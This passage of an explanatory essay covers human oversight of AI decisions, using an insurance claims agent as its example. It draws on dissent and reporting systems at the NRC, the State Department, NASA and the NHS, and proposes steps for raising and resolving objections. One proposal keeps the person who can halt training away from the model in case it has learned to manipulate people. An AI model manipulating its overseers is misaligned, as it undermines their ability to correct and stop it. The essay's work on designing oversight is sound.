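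The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of the quality of oversight, which depends on whether the overseer overrides the right cases. The judges may have been ignoring good advice, while the dermatologists accepted bad advice.

Some people who oversee AI can tell when it is wrong. In 2020, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused a risk tool to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. One likely reason is that they had heard the call, whereas the tool relied on county records. An insurance claims handler who has listened to a customer describe a damaged pipe has a similar advantage.

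There is much less direct evidence on how targets and blame affect overrides. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) warns that automation can lead people to rely on the system too much, lose track of the situation and lose their skills. A handler who has approved rejections for a year may have become worse at reading a policy. *Don't blame me* (2026) points out that using software to restrict an overseer's choices may make decisions safer but weaken the moral responsibility that was the reason for having a human there.

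*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overseers make their own judgment before seeing the system's recommendation, give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and have a workload that leaves time to think. It also recommends that organizations audit a sample of overseers' agreements and include in their training cases in which the system is known to be wrong. The insurer could go further and slip 20 rejections it knows to be wrong into the handler's files each month. If the handler approved 12 of them, the insurer would know that its safeguard was missing most errors.

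### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware that people tend to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop the system. Under Article 26, organizations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

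Article 14 probably would not cover the claims agent. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not the handling of home insurance claims.

It is also unclear how regulators will tell whether oversight works. According to *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), tests are likely to range from simple checklists to experiments. A checklist takes few resources and can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have been trained. An experiment could show whether staff notice errors and press the button, but many auditors may lack the expertise to run one.

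Even good oversight of this kind corrects individual decisions but leaves the agent's rule unchanged. Article 14 doesn't give the handler a right to challenge the rule or to receive an answer. Other fields have procedures for both.

### Reports to an agency that cannot punish

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. They reported it to United, but the warning did not reach TWA.

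The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA reports of safety incidents. Analysts read each report, may call the reporter with questions, and then remove identifying details. They alert the FAA and others to serious hazards. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. When the FAA learns of a violation another way, it waives the penalty if the violation was unintentional, the person reported it to NASA within ten days, and they have had no other violation in the past five years.

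The system has received about two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. But reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports about a hazard doesn't show how common it is. NASA also cannot order anyone to fix a hazard.

The waiver would be especially useful to overseers. A claims handler might approve 30 of the AI system's rejections of burst-pipe claims before noticing that the system was wrongly rejecting them, so reporting the fault would mean admitting to 30 mistakes. An insurer that disciplined handlers for those approvals would give them a reason to keep quiet.

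### Authority to stop the work

A report may arrive too late to prevent harm, so some workplaces let staff stop the work themselves. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the example of Toyota's production lines, where anyone who suspects a threat to quality or safety can pull a cord to halt production. Many construction and manufacturing firms have stop-work programs that let employees refuse hazardous work without retaliation. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that workers may refuse a task if they reasonably fear death or serious injury, though Hastings-Woodhouse notes that this right doesn't let them halt other people's work.

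People who have the authority to object must also be willing to use it. Airlines train junior crew members to be assertive because accidents often involve poor communication, particularly from junior to senior staff.

Long use in factories shows that a company can give this power to ordinary workers and still function. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a production-line worker can often see the defect, while the claims handler suspects a pattern in files they mostly cannot see.

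### Expert panels at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a formal process for "differing professional opinions" in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island meltdown. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) describes how it worked until recently:

1. An employee or contractor who disagreed with an established position would normally discuss it with managers first, then submit a written objection.
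2. A program manager screened the objection within 10 business days and could try to settle it informally.
3. A panel, normally of three experts, reviewed it. The objector could nominate candidates for one of the seats, and the objector's own supervisor could not be the chair.
4. The panel agreed on a summary of the issues with the objector, investigated, and aimed to report within 75 business days.
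5. A senior official, who did not have to follow the panel's advice, gave a decision with reasons. The goal for the whole process was 135 business days.
6. Employees could appeal and expect a decision within 77 business days. Contractors could not appeal.

The panel was supposed to ignore the objector's possible motives. An objector who wanted confidentiality could use a surrogate, a manager who passed messages back and forth. The process did not accept objections if nobody knew who had made them.

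The process has changed some decisions. In 2019, an employee's objection about reactor fuel led the agency to clarify its policies, though only after the employee appealed an initial rejection, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Stifling Dissent*. But the process was slow, with most cases from 2005 to 2013 taking 200 to 300 days. From 2010 to 2018, staff filed only about three cases a year, and almost 15 a year under a simpler process for challenging draft decisions.

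Objectors also reported retaliation. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey in which three quarters of objectors said they had received poor performance reviews after objecting, and 63 percent felt excluded from work activities. Only 32 percent thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. The commission's inspector general substantiated several of the claims about poor reviews.

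In a later survey, from 2016, 100 percent of respondents reported negative consequences, but there may have been only one respondent (Lochbaum 2018, *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*). The NRC's 2015 survey of its whole workforce is more reliable. In that survey, 68 percent said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation.

In March 2026, the NRC changed the process to make it much faster. It now aims to decide differing professional opinions in 11 to 21 business days and objections to drafts in 11 to 15, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff rank each objection by its importance to safety, check whether the agency has already dealt with the issue, and work on nothing else until they finish. Two trials took an average of 7.5 business days.

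*Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) summarizes a workshop where former NRC officials had called for changes in this direction. They wanted the agency to keep hearing dissent but spend less effort on minor issues. However, both trials concerned drafts, so they don't show that a panel can settle a hard dispute over an established position in 21 days. In a 2018 survey, most objectors cared more about whether the process was effective than about how long it took.

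### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, distinguishes channels that resolve a dissent from channels that only report it to leaders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process has to end in a decision on the disputed question. The State Department's Dissent Channel, created in 1971, only has to deliver the dissent to senior officials and produce a reply. The department's policy planning staff must acknowledge a message within two working days, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017).

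A reply may fail to address the objection. Several former employees told the Project On Government Oversight that recent replies may just restate existing policy. Joseph Cassidy, a diplomat who challenged the embassy's political strategy in Iraq, doesn't recall receiving a formal response. Much later, Cassidy heard informally that the message had merit, but not enough to stop what was already under way.

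US State Department staff typically send between five and ten messages a year through the Dissent Channel, though they sent a record 33 in 1977. The Foreign Service Journal maintains that these messages do influence policy, sometimes years later. A dissent in 2013 prompted leaders to reconsider how the department divided responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan. In 2021, embassy staff in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Taliban could take over much sooner than others expected, but little was done to speed up the withdrawal (The Foreign Service Journal, 2025). Most messages stay secret, so outsiders cannot tell which outcome is more common. Critics quoted in The Foreign Service Journal (2013) compare the channel to a steam valve that lets employees vent without giving them real influence.

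Some messages have leaked. In early 2017, more than 1,000 employees signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban, and it soon reached the press. The White House press secretary responded that the signers "should either get with the program or they can go". Having many signers protects each one, but it also makes a leak more likely because more people see the text.

The department forbids retaliation but has done little to people who broke the rule. In 1978, a department board found that an ambassador had retaliated against a labor officer who used the channel, but it imposed no penalty. In the 1990s, another ambassador punished two subordinates for dissenting. She received a formal reprimand and kept her job.

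Recent events may have made staff more cautious. In March 2025, a group of officers sent a dissent opposing the dismantling of the US foreign aid agency, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *Honoring Excellence and Constructive Dissent* (2026). One of them says the Secretary of State publicly denied that the dissent existed. The State Department now also judges officers on their "fidelity", which includes "zealously executing" government policy, according to Fedweek's *'Fidelity' to Current Policies Now Part of Foreign Service Evaluations*.

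Rohit Nepal, an officer of the diplomats' union, writes in *Fidelity, Dissent, and Hypocrisy* that staff now sense someone quietly judging every email and Teams message for loyalty. Nepal speaks for one side of a labor dispute, but the worry is plausible. Someone whose promotion depends on a score for agreeing with the boss would find little comfort in a ban on retaliation.

### Guardians in England's health service

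England's National Health Service (NHS) relies on people more than on written procedures to help workers raise concerns. More than 1,500 "Freedom to Speak Up Guardians" work in hospitals and other health organizations. Workers can talk to a guardian confidentially, and the guardian presses managers to respond promptly and makes sure the worker hears what happened.

Staff use guardians far more than the American channels, even allowing for the size of the health service. *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (National Guardian's Office, 2026) records 37,770 cases in the year to March 2026, up from 7,087 in 2017–18. Only 12.4 percent were anonymous, so most people were willing to tell a guardian who they were. Many cases concerned colleagues' behavior, but 6,618 involved patient safety or the quality of care.

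People reported suffering harm for speaking up in 2.9 percent of cases, which is encouraging, though the figure could miss retaliation that began after the guardian recorded the case. Of the 10,387 people who gave feedback, 75.9 percent said they would speak up again, down from 85.3 percent in 2019–20. The share who said "no" has stayed close to 3 percent, and most of the decline comes from more people answering "I don't know".

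Guardians cannot order a hospital to fix anything. In the 2025 NHS staff survey, 71.1 percent of staff felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55.5 percent trusted their organization to address them, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report* (2026). Hospitals must keep their guardians in 2026–27, but the government decided to close the national office that trained them and published these figures. The closure may make it harder to see whether the system still works.

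### A proposal for a government AI project

Hastings-Woodhouse combines several of these ideas in a proposal for a scenario in which the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. Technical staff would have a dissent channel modeled on the NRC's. The channel would have to resolve concerns, not just receive them, and internal auditors could serve on the panel. Dissenters could stay anonymous by working through a surrogate, and could appeal.

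Any member of the technical staff could immediately halt a model's training by contacting a designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who asked for the halt might have to justify it to compliance and risk teams within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the project's board would have the final say.

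The proposal draws on interviews with experts, and nobody has tested it. Its most useful idea for an ordinary employer is to let a junior person start a short pause that only a senior person can extend.

### Six steps for the claims handler

An insurer could adapt these designs as follows:

1. The handler objects by a route that neither the claims agent nor the company's AI assistant processes, such as an outside phone line. No study tests this step on its own, but it keeps the assistant from turning the warning into "feedback on the claims tool".
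2. A named person outside the claims department reads the objection and acts as the handler's surrogate. The NHS guardians are good evidence that staff will use such a person, though not that more faults get fixed.
3. The surrogate can hold the agent's rejections for "wear" for two working days while people review them. The agent continues to pay valid claims. Factories have long experience with stopping work, but there is little evidence from automated decisions.
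4. The insurer acknowledges the objection within two working days and answers it in writing within 15. It says how many rejections it checked, how many were wrong and whether it will change the rule. Research on futility gives good reason to expect that real answers encourage people to speak. The State Department's experience suggests that a deadline alone is not enough.
5. The handler can appeal to a board committee that had no part in the first decision. The NRC's reactor fuel case shows that an appeal can succeed after a rejection, but it is a single case.
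6. The insurer keeps the number of overrides and objections out of performance scores. The poor reviews at the NRC are good evidence of the problem, but not that this remedy solves it.

Under the sixth step, reviewers could still check the handler's work by taking a random sample of approvals and overrides and judging whether each was correct. This would identify careless handlers without penalizing careful ones for disagreeing with the agent often.

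The steps would protect the handler better than they would protect the analyst with evidence against an executive, because a sudden pause, like a sudden audit, can reveal who prompted it. The insurer could hide who prompted a pause by also pausing functions at random. A garbled survey could then show whether handlers feel free to use the system.

### False alarms, delay and misuse

Suppose the agent rejects 40 water-damage claims a day, a person needs 20 minutes to review each one, and a wrong rejection costs the customer $3,000. Reviewing the rejections from a two-day pause takes about 27 hours, which costs $1,200 at $45 an hour. If the handler is right and one rejection in ten is wrong, the pause saves eight customers a total of $24,000. Pausing is worthwhile if more than one alarm in 20 is correct.

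This assumes that reviewers catch every error and that the customers would otherwise never have been paid. Customers also get the benefits, while the insurer pays for the review and for the claims it would have rejected. An executive who looks only at the insurer's costs will therefore consider even a correct alarm expensive, which is a reason to give the decision to someone outside the claims department.

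Pausing a whole system could do more harm than pausing one function. If an insurer stopped its AI agent completely, families with flooded homes would wait longer for undisputed payments. Someone who oversees a hospital's triage software might not be able to stop it safely until a backup procedure is in place.

Ranking objections by importance, as the NRC now does, saves time but can underrate an error that repeats. One wrongly rejected claim for $3,000 looks minor, but the same error in 500 files costs customers $1.5 million. The person who ranks the objection should estimate how many decisions are affected by the rule behind the decision, and should not be the person who chose the AI agent.

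Staff could also abuse the power to pause. A handler who resents the agent for replacing colleagues might object every week. Hastings-Woodhouse raises a more serious case, in which an insider sabotages a project by pretending to be worried about safety. Requiring senior approval for longer pauses limits the damage. The insurer could also copy the NRC's rule against reopening a settled issue unless someone has significant new information. The handler would then need new cases to object again, which is reasonable as long as the first answer dealt with the old ones.

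The NRC's experience suggests that frivolous objections would be rare. The agency makes thousands of decisions a year, and its staff formally challenge about ten or fewer. But fear of a bad review could explain some of that restraint, so an insurer that received no objections would still need to check a sample of the agent's rejections.
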